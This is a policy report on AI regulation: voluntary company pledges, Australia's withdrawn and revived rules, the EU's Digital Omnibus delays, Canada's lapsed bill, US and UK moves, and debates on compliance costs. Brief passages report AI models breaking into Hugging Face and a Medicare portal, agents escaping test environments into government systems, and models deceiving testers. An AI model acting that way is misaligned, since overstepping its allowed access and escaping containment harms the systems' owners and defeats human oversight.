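The guidance comes in a short version for beginners and a detailed one for technical staff and governance professionals. The guidance is easier for small businesses to follow but is no more binding.

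Voluntary guidance may achieve little by itself, because businesses that already think they use AI responsibly have little reason to read it. The *Responsible AI Index 2024*, a survey commissioned by the National AI Centre, found that 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29% of cases. The survey came out alongside the 2024 voluntary standard, so it describes the problem the standard was meant to solve, not the standard's effect. The department concluded at the time that voluntary measures would not be enough.

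### Whether companies keep their pledges

The most detailed check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric, then searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies met it. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

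The companies' record on the Seoul commitments is also mixed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks in 2025. Some of the other eight may still have kept their promise, because they published more general documents and the commitments do not specify exactly what a framework must look like. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and finished it in August 2025. The frameworks varied in quality, and Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve low marks.

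Google had a framework, but critics accused the company of breaking the transparency part of the Seoul commitments. It made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and did not publish a report on its safety tests until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling this a breach. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version that anyone could use counted as a release, and the commitments do not designate anyone to settle it.

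These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A developer that guards its weights well but says nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would get zero from Wang and colleagues, and would score below one with weaker defences and an informative web page. The average of 17% is therefore strong evidence that the public cannot verify the promise about weights, but weak evidence that the weights are easy to steal.

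A high score doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI led the ranking in 2025, and the next year its models broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The rubric covered the eight commitments of 2023, none of which was specifically about keeping a model contained during training. The scores also depend on how the researchers interpret vague promises and weight each one. A company could lose as many points for saying little about its research on discrimination as about its security.

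Researchers also can't tell from the scores whether a pledge changed what a company did. Microsoft had employed a team to attack its own AI systems since 2018, five years before it promised the White House to do such testing. To isolate the effect of the pledge, researchers would need to know what each company did before and after signing, and what similar companies did without signing. Most of the leading American developers signed, so few companies are left for comparison.

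## How binding rules were delayed, withdrawn and revived

Canadian ministers presented their 2023 voluntary code for generative AI as a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI law, but Parliament never passed one. Australia, the EU, the United States and Britain have also postponed, dropped or weakened binding rules since 2024. Only Australia has since announced new binding rules, which differ from its original ones.

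| Jurisdiction | Original rule or plan | What happened to it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ten guardrails for high-risk AI, proposed September 2024 | Government dropped them in December 2025 | Duties for frontier developers announced, but no bill |
| EU | High-risk duties due in August 2026 and August 2027 | Legislators postponed them in July 2026 | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
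| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 | No federal AI statute (as of early 2026) |
| US federal government | Executive order of October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No comprehensive statute; several rival drafts |
| Colorado | Law on algorithmic discrimination, signed May 2024 | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it | Narrower law, due in January 2027 |
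| United Kingdom | Law on the most powerful models, promised July 2024 | Government never introduced a bill | Prime minister wants international principles first |

### Australia withdraws its guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (September 2024) set out the ten guardrails and offered three ways to make them binding. Parliament could amend existing laws one sector at a time, putting the rules for a diagnostic program in medical law and those for a lending program in financial law. It could pass a framework act with common definitions and duties, and amend other laws to match. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

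A Senate committee chose the third option that November. It wanted a dedicated law on high-risk uses with a non-exhaustive list of examples, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The list would have had to include general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

The Labor government won re-election in May 2025 without having introduced a bill. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, urged it to pause work on the guardrails. On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead of mandatory guardrails. Jose (2025) reported in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* that industry minister Tim Ayres said the aim was to balance innovation against risk.

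*Keep Australians safe*, the chapter on safety in the Australian Government's plan, gives more detailed reasons: most Australian laws apply whatever technology a company uses, existing regulators know their own industries, and officials can fix particular problems as they appear. The government added that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

Fifteen months earlier, the same government had called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" to deal with the distinct risks of AI. A Treasury review had since found that consumer law protects people who buy AI products as well as it protects other shoppers. But that finding has little bearing on a rejected job applicant, who has bought nothing. The government had changed its view of what existing laws could do more than it had changed the laws themselves.

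Those laws remained in force. They include enforceable industry codes on online safety and criminal penalties for sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, which Parliament clarified in August 2024. From 10 December 2026, a privacy amendment passed in late 2024 will also require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people.

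The government also created an AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years. The institute tests frontier models and advises regulators but is not itself a regulator, as the Australian Government (2026) stated in its reply to the Senate committee. The government replied in April 2026, more than a year after the committee's final report, and again named existing laws as the foundation.

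### Australia's second plan

The government turned back towards legislation in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney. A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that he expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. The speech was mainly about the terms on which foreign companies could invest. Albanese warned against handing control of national security to "foreign monopolies", but also wanted frontier developers to build in Australia. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, Ayres described the standards as a way to secure AI investment "on Australia's terms".

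Both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI told Services Australia that one of its models had entered the Medicare statistics portal.

The committee sent Albanese early advice in a letter on 12 October. Xinhua reported that the committee proposed placing independent experts inside AI companies and letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. The committee also asked for an immediate review of how the government protects its data, a review of copyright law, and a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI.

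David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. A news agency saw a marked-up draft on which a senior adviser from the office had made suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The two chairs, one from Labor and one from the opposition, insisted that the committee worked independently. The draft does not show whether the committee changed any recommendation in response to the comments.

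Albanese announced the six duties for frontier developers on 10 November. According to EconoTimes, they would apply to all such companies operating in Australia, and the government presented them as a way to build trust and attract investment. The government had given much the same reasons for its 2024 guardrails and for its decision to drop them.

The committee published its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that these include:

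- the safety regulator that Albanese had already announced
- a new parliamentary committee to keep watch on AI
- payment for creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that do not comply
- earlier consultation between employers and staff about AI at work

The committee also supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. In return, it wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use and conditions placed on the companies training the models. The recommendations have no legal force unless the government acts on them.

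Australia's new plan covers less than the old one. The 2024 guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses such as hiring, and the department was considering whether to apply them to general-purpose models as well. The November duties apply only to developers of the most advanced models. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would have no new duties, and neither would a supermarket that uses it. If the software ran on a frontier model, an independent evaluator would examine that model, but probably for dangers such as hacking rather than for whether it marks down applicants over 50.

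Some groups want rules for uses as well as models. The 2024 Senate committee asked for one law covering both. In August 2025, the Australian Council of Trade Unions proposed requiring employers to reach an agreement with staff before introducing AI. The joint committee heard that workers often feel management imposes AI on them, but it asked the government only to encourage consultation, which employers would be free to skip.

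### The EU's Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking the European Commission to postpone much of the AI Act for two years. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that there would be no pause or grace period. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

The Commission's main stated reason was that companies could not prepare without the harmonised standards, which were late. Many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules either. The Commission also wanted to cut administrative costs, as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive.

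The Commission first proposed a flexible date. The duties for uses listed in Annex III would begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the interval would be twelve months and the final date 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states preferred certainty and made the two final dates the fixed start dates. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties will begin even if some standards are still missing.

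The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III would have applied. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for products by 12 months.

The delay also lets more products avoid the duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. To qualify for this exemption, a hiring program originally had to be on sale before August 2026, but now it can go on sale as late as 1 December 2027. Software changes often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption, though a maker could put off a major redesign to keep it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned.

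Most of the other changes eased companies' obligations by weakening the duty to train staff, making concessions to mid-sized companies and allowing more time to add hidden marks. The wider permission to use sensitive data to look for bias could make systems fairer. The amendment also gave the AI Office oversight of most applications that developers build on their own models.

The amendment made the Act stricter in one respect, by adding the ban on "nudification" apps. Support for the ban grew after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026.

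The amendment left several important parts of the Act alone:

- the eight bans in force since February 2025
- the duties for general-purpose models, and the AI Office's power to enforce them from 2 August 2026
- the duties to disclose deepfakes and tell people they are talking to a machine
- the maximum fines

Legislators also rejected one of the Commission's proposed cuts, which would have ended the requirement for developers to register Annex III systems they had decided were exempt. Without registration, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing a developer that wrongly exempted itself.

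In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a second AI law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. A revised directive on defective products, which explicitly covers software, remains. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost a job because of a biased program could not rely on it.

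### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of a larger bill on privacy. Those responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the system and publish a plain description of it. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

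The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Companies could not tell whether the bill covered them, and civil society groups complained that the government had consulted too few people before drafting it. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that named seven classes of use, including employment, healthcare and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems.

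A House of Commons committee was still examining Canada's bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign, and suspended Parliament. Under Canadian procedure, the suspension ended every government bill that had not passed. Four months earlier, Australia's department had cited the bill as one of the foreign laws that its guardrails should match.

Mark Carney's government, which won the election in April 2025, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon said in June that he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. By early 2026 the government had not introduced a replacement for the act.

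Narrower rules have taken its place. The voluntary code still exists, and an AI safety institute has studied advanced models since November 2024. A directive first issued in 2019 requires federal departments to assess the impact of an automated system before it helps to decide matters such as visas or benefits. Two provinces have rules for private companies. Since September 2023 Quebec has required businesses to tell people when a computer alone has made a decision about them, and to explain it on request. Since January 2026 most Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have had to say in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. No Ontario rule requires them to test the AI for bias, as the federal bill might have.

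### The US executive order and the fight over state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president require information from industry. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

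President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later, in a new order, he described Biden's approach as a barrier to innovation and told agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked one. The AI safety institute continued, with more emphasis on national security, and a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which predated Biden's order, remained available.

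Trump's allies then tried to stop the states from setting their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Late that year, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to do so. In a framework published in March 2026, it asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child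 protection.

The threat did not stop every state. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026, and New York kept a weaker version of its own. Colorado retreated, though its governor had wanted changes long before the order.

### Colorado cuts back its law

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions on jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and similar matters. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and let people appeal against adverse decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but wrote to legislators about his reservations and asked them to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

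They could not agree on how to amend the act. Technology companies and many local employers thought the duties too broad and too costly, while consumer groups and unions wanted to keep developers responsible for biased products. After a first attempt to amend the act failed in May 2025, a special session in August only postponed it to 30 June 2026. The federal order of December then singled out the act, suggesting it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department supported the company.

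In May 2026, weeks before the deadline, Colorado replaced the act. The new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the yearly assessments. It still requires companies to tell people when automated technology plays a material part in an important decision. If the decision goes against them, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. Employers will therefore not have to look for bias before a rejected applicant objects.

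Federal law on discrimination in employment, housing and credit applies throughout, as does Colorado's own. What the state lost was mainly the preventive part.

### Rival proposals in Congress

The federal proposals of 2026 differ on whether Congress should weaken, replace or go beyond the state laws. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped to defeat the ten-year ban proposed in 2025, published a draft that would override state laws on catastrophic risk but impose a federal duty of care on developers. A bipartisan House draft borrows California's compute threshold. Both drafts would replace the state laws they override with some federal duties, which the ban would not have done.

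Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the list of traits would make existing AI systems illegal. That month Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

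None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### Britain's promised bill

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new Parliament's agenda, the Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not list an AI bill among those it would introduce that year. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. That summer the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, talked of a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant more delay. The government had still not introduced a bill by 22 September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

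Laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights still apply to AI, but Parliament loosened data protection law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets companies make important decisions by computer alone in more circumstances, provided that people can challenge the result and have a human review it.

Two parliamentary committees have asked for more. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and none in charge of coordinating them. The committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and AI that flags workers for discipline without good cause. It found that large developers can too easily pass liability to the smaller organisations that use their products.

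The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one law for the whole supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. That goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which concerned only the most powerful models. Heaton compares the proposal to the EU's AI Act, but the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's current approach was fit for purpose.

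The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, focuses on frontier models and identifies ten gaps. For example, British authorities have no statutory right of access to a model and no power to stop a dangerous one. Developers have no duty to report incidents or to contain models they use only in-house.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a British bill. A G20 agreement could cover far more developers than a British law, but it could take years, and companies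 would not have to obey it until each country passed its own rules.

### Why governments changed course

Companies lobbied against binding rules in all of these places, so lobbying alone cannot explain why the results differ. The clearest test is the EU, where the Commission refused companies' request for a delay in July 2025 but proposed one in November, after the standards bodies had admitted that they needed exceptional measures to finish their work. Legislators then postponed the duties that depended on standards. They kept the duties for general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice, even though Meta and others disliked those duties. Missing standards therefore explain the delay well, but not the weaker duty to train staff or the concessions for mid-sized companies, which reflect the campaign to cut costs.

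Elections and changes of leader mattered most where a rule was easy to undo. Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, and Canada's bill lapsed when Trudeau suspended Parliament. The Commission needed the consent of the European Parliament and the member states to change the AI Act. That process took eight months and postponed rules rather than repealing them. Elections explain less in Australia and Britain, where the party that promised binding rules in 2024 was still in office when it dropped or delayed them.

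Trade pressure is harder to measure, because governments rarely admit to giving way. US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The report about Britain's bill fits this explanation. In Australia, the plan that dropped the guardrails also mentioned a forthcoming technology deal with the United States. That does not prove a connection, and the duties announced a year later would fall mainly on American developers. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, so American pressure did not cause that, though it may have discouraged a replacement.

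Incidents have revived some rules, though they usually lead to rules against whatever has just gone wrong. The Grok images helped to produce a ban on nudification apps, and the Medicare breach turned Australia's plan towards model security and prompt notification. The breach probably hastened that plan but did not start it. Albanese had promised legislation in July and Parliament had set up its committee in August, both before the government knew of the breach.

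High-risk uses have had no incident of this kind. A program that marks down older applicants harms them one at a time, and most never find out, so a prime minister has little reason to respond publicly. Even a dramatic incident may not be enough to bring about legislation. The British business committee cited AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered government systems, and twelve days later Burnham still put international principles ahead of a bill.

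## The arguments for and against binding rules

Supporters and opponents of binding rules both want people to trust AI and companies to invest in it. They disagree about how much existing law covers, what new rules would cost, and how companies and customers would respond.

### Whether existing law is enough

In August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission urged a pause in work on the guardrails so that officials could first look for gaps in existing law, according to a summary by the law firm Allens, *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), came out in December, after the government had dropped the guardrails, and still calls AI-specific regulation a "last resort".

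The Productivity Commission wants laws to address harms, whatever technology causes them. If an employer discriminates against an applicant, it should not matter whether a manager or a program made the choice. A law aimed only at AI would miss an employer who discriminated using a spreadsheet, and would become outdated sooner. The Commission's model is Australia's 2024 law on sexual deepfakes, which makes it a crime to share a sexual image without consent, whether the image is real or fake. Some reviews had already found few gaps in existing law. The medicines regulator judged its own legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although it thought words such as "manufacturer" might need new definitions.

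The Productivity Commission also had three objections to the guardrails themselves. It argued that they did not account for what other laws already required, so a maker of diagnostic software might have to do similar paperwork twice. It also objected that they might have classed every general-purpose model above some technical threshold as high-risk, including ordinary chatbots, and that they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, which do not directly prevent harm.

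The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Besides the difficulty of suing over AI, it pointed out that Australia has rules on how companies develop gene and nuclear technologies, but few on how they develop AI. As a result, regulators may not be able to find out how a developer trained a model.

Legal scholars at the Human Technology Institute replied that the main gaps were known. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, list privacy, discrimination, consumer, employment, copyright and online safety law, along with automated decisions by government. They call a review of all Australian law "Herculean" and unnecessary. They propose a quick review while the government drafts a framework act with default definitions and duties, which other statutes could vary. The act would presume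 that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for its effects, even if AI helped make the decision. Santow had advised the government on the guardrails, so he was partly defending his own work.

The Productivity Commission answered that guardrails drafted at the same time as the reviews would not benefit from them. Davis and his co-authors warned that delay would leave people exposed and lead to hasty laws after a crisis. Most business groups that made submissions, including Amazon and the Business Council of Australia, favoured delay, while unions and child-safety groups opposed it. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* supported the reviews and the "last resort" principle but opposed the pause.

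Each side could cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used a crude formula to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but payouts to the people affected reached A$2.4 billion. Robodebt was not AI, so a law limited to AI would not have covered it, which supports the Productivity Commission's position. Those who want checks beforehand could point out that the scheme was unlawful under existing statutes, yet ran for about four years before the government conceded this in court.

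A law can be neutral about technology and still aim to prevent harm. Parliament could require tests of any automated system that makes important decisions about people, whether it uses a language model or simple arithmetic. The Productivity Commission accepts this approach for cars, which must meet design rules before anyone may import them. The Commission's case is weakest for frontier models, because laws on medicines, lending or employment barely cover how a developer should test a model for hacking or protect its weights.

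### What compliance costs

Many of the published cost estimates for the EU's AI Act come from a single study, which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies did for the European Commission before the Act was final. The study estimated that complying would raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to 17%. A new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and another €71,400 a year to maintain.

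In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to argue that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) responds that the critics apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending. CEPS assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, which by itself would cut the total to about €3 billion. The 17% is also the figure for a firm that does none of the required work already, and most firms at least check that their products are accurate.

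| Published figure | What it measures | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | One high-risk system worth about €170,000, in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment | The firm already has a quality system |
| Up to 17% | Extra cost of one high-risk system | The firm does none of the required work already |
| About €400,000 | Setting up a quality system and maintaining it for a year | The firm has no quality system and pays the highest estimate |
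| More than €30 billion | The whole European economy, 2021–2025 | The 17% applies to all AI spending |
| €150–50,000 | Small firms' own estimates of their total cost | Few firms answered, and before the high-risk duties applied |

Much of the difference comes from whether the quality system is counted. Ben Mueller, who wrote the critical paper, said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that his figure included it. European Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. That assumption is fair for a maker of medical scanners but doubtful for a start-up that sells hiring software.

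*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both early figures, the 17% and the €400,000. The consultancy Intellera (2022) made a separate estimate for small firms but based it on the CEPS study, so it is not independent confirmation.

Suppose a firm with 20 employees sells 200 employers a program that ranks job applicants, earns €2 million a year and has no quality system. On the CEPS figures, it would pay between €264,400 and €401,400 in the first year, or 13% to 20% of its revenue. Over five years, it would pay an average of €110,000 to €137,400 a year, or 5.5% to 6.9% of revenue, which is roughly €550 to €690 per customer. If the firm already had half of the system, the average would fall to between €90,700 and €104,400. The cost is heavy, but the firm could probably survive it if customers accepted higher prices. The final Act also lets small firms run simpler systems,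 so the real cost may be lower.

The Act would leave most small firms unaffected because its main duties concern only high-risk uses, according to a European Commission finding cited in an Irish government document. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) includes results from a panel of 106 businesses, most of them small. Their most common difficulty with the Act was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, which accounted for 30% of answers, while resource constraints accounted for 12%. Nearly three-quarters of the businesses came from Greece, Poland and Spain, so the panel does not represent Europe as a whole.

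Eunews (2025) reported that the European Commission expected simpler paperwork for small and mid-sized firms to save at least €225 million a year. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers a package of digital laws, including those on privacy and cookies.

For frontier developers, the cost of testing and documentation is small compared with the cost of developing the model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that compliance for one model would take five people three months at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluations. At $400,000 a year per person, the staff time would cost $500,000, or 0.5% of the development cost of a $100 million model. The analysis concerned a draft of the Act and did not count the cost of delaying a release, which could be far larger.

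Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers a rough comparison. The Productivity Commission cites a 2018 industry survey in which firms with at least 5,000 employees reported spending more than $3 million on average to prepare for the law. It also cites Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), who found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American ones. But the GDPR applies to almost every organisation with customers or staff, whereas the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The law was also partly intended to reduce how much personal data firms store.

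Compliance costs have to be weighed against the cost of the harm AI can cause. Davis and his co-authors complain that the Productivity Commission forecast a gain of A$116 billion from AI over ten years without a comparable estimate of the harm. They cite a Dutch system that falsely accused families of childcare fraud, which affected 35,000 families and will cost at least A$1.8 billion. They also cite an audit of the Australian Taxation Office, which was using 43 AI models but had not completed an ethics assessment for 74% of them. These cases show that failures can be expensive, but they don't show how many failures a guardrail would have prevented.

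### Innovation, adoption and trust

Critics say binding rules discourage investment. Supporters say people will not use AI they distrust, so good rules would increase adoption. Both sides rely heavily on what companies and the public say in surveys and submissions.

The Australian Information Industry Association told the Productivity Commission that uncertainty over regulation had created a "wait-and-see" effect. Two companies made similar complaints, but neither simply wanted the government to leave AI alone. MYOB, which makes accounting software, asked for clarity about the guardrails' timing and about who would be responsible for what. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but also said that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". These statements support deciding soon more than they support deciding against rules.

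Davis and his co-authors make the same point about long-term investments, which a later change in the law could make worthless. The Productivity Commission replies that a new statute also creates uncertainty until courts interpret it. The EU's experience supports this reply, since developers needed almost 150 pages of draft guidance to work out which uses were high-risk.

The argument from trust has a similar weakness, since many people evidently use AI tools they do not trust. Australia's industry department said in 2024 that low public trust was slowing adoption. But in a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues found that 46% were willing to trust AI, while 66% used it regularly. The Productivity Commission cites a Stanford index in which the United States, Germany, Britain and Australia were the least optimistic about AI, yet the United States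 attracts by far the most AI investment. Trust may matter more when people have a lot to lose, such as when a hospital wants to use AI to diagnose them.

Firm size also seems to affect AI adoption. According to the Productivity Commission, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI by early 2025, but only 33% of those with fewer than five had. The same laws applied to both groups, so money and expertise probably explain more of the gap than regulation does.

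Studies that measure behaviour partly support the critics. Technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States after the GDPR, according to research that the Productivity Commission cites. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the number of new apps entering Google's app store fell by half. The Productivity Commission warns that most of this evidence covers only the short term, and that the GDPR also affected many American firms, which makes comparisons with them less reliable. Davis and his co-authors say there is "little, if any" evidence that privacy law stifles innovation. That goes too far, but they are right that a count of missing apps leaves out the harm the law prevented.

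A ban can disrupt work quickly. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that when Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians used tools that get around blocks. This is weak evidence about the effect of a duty to test a product, because such a duty leaves the product on sale.

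Medical devices are a closer comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration checks many of them before sale. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind took 34% longer to win approval than later ones, and that approval was faster once the regulator had published clear guidelines. Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the agency relaxed its rules for certain types of device, innovation increased, especially among small firms, and injuries did not measurably rise. Injuries from some devices fell, possibly because the makers became easier to sue.

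Rogers's results are some of the best evidence against heavy checks before sale. But the agency relaxed its rules for devices it already understood well, and regulators do not understand frontier models as well. The threat of lawsuits also protects patients better than it protects job applicants whom a program has rejected, because patients usually know which implant failed.

### Detailed rules and disclosure laws

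EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act before they passed it, which critics take as proof that detailed law cannot keep up with AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that enforcement has the same problem, because an AI system will probably have changed by the time human experts finish checking it. It proposes automating more of the checking.

In his October 2026 report on state frontier AI laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, John Bailey would begin with disclosure instead. If researchers discover a new way for models to deceive their testers, a company can rewrite its safety framework within weeks, without waiting for a legislature, and the public can see what has changed. CSIS also sees signs of a consensus on published frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules.

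ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that disclosure may be too slow in an emergency. If a company reports that its model is about to cause a catastrophe, officials need a plan and the legal power to act, which SB 53 does not provide. Bailey could reply that disclosure is only a starting point, and that legislators will write better emergency powers once they know more about the risks. That works only if companies disclose enough for legislators to learn from and no emergency comes before those powers are in place.

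Some provisions in detailed laws also become outdated faster than others. A duty to have a risk management system is about as useful for a new model as for an old one. Lists of uses, compute thresholds and technical standards become outdated sooner, and these have caused much of the EU's trouble. The European Commission can change the lists and thresholds without a new statute, but it has been slow to do so. Delays in setting standards and appointing national authorities could also raise compliance costs, according to the Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment, in a Council of the EU document.

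Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments should spend less effort on choosing rules and more on building institutions that can produce them. The paper proposes a register of frontier models, so that officials know which models exist, and a register of AI agents, so that someone can trace an agent that caused damage. It also proposes a "regulatory market", in which private firms compete to regulate AI developers and the government checks that those firms achieve the results it has set. Private regulators could update their methods quickly, but they might also compete to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories chose and paid them.

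Others doubt the need for a new regulator of any kind. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Frazier would limit new oversight to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty is holding back important development. Frontier safety is arguably a market failure, since a developer whose model helped start an epidemic could never pay for all the damage.

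### Whether rules favour large firms

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a competitor with €200 million in revenue paid the same €110,000 to €137,400 a year as the hiring firm with €2 million, it would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue. Even if both companies can comply with a rule, it may make it harder for the smaller one to compete.

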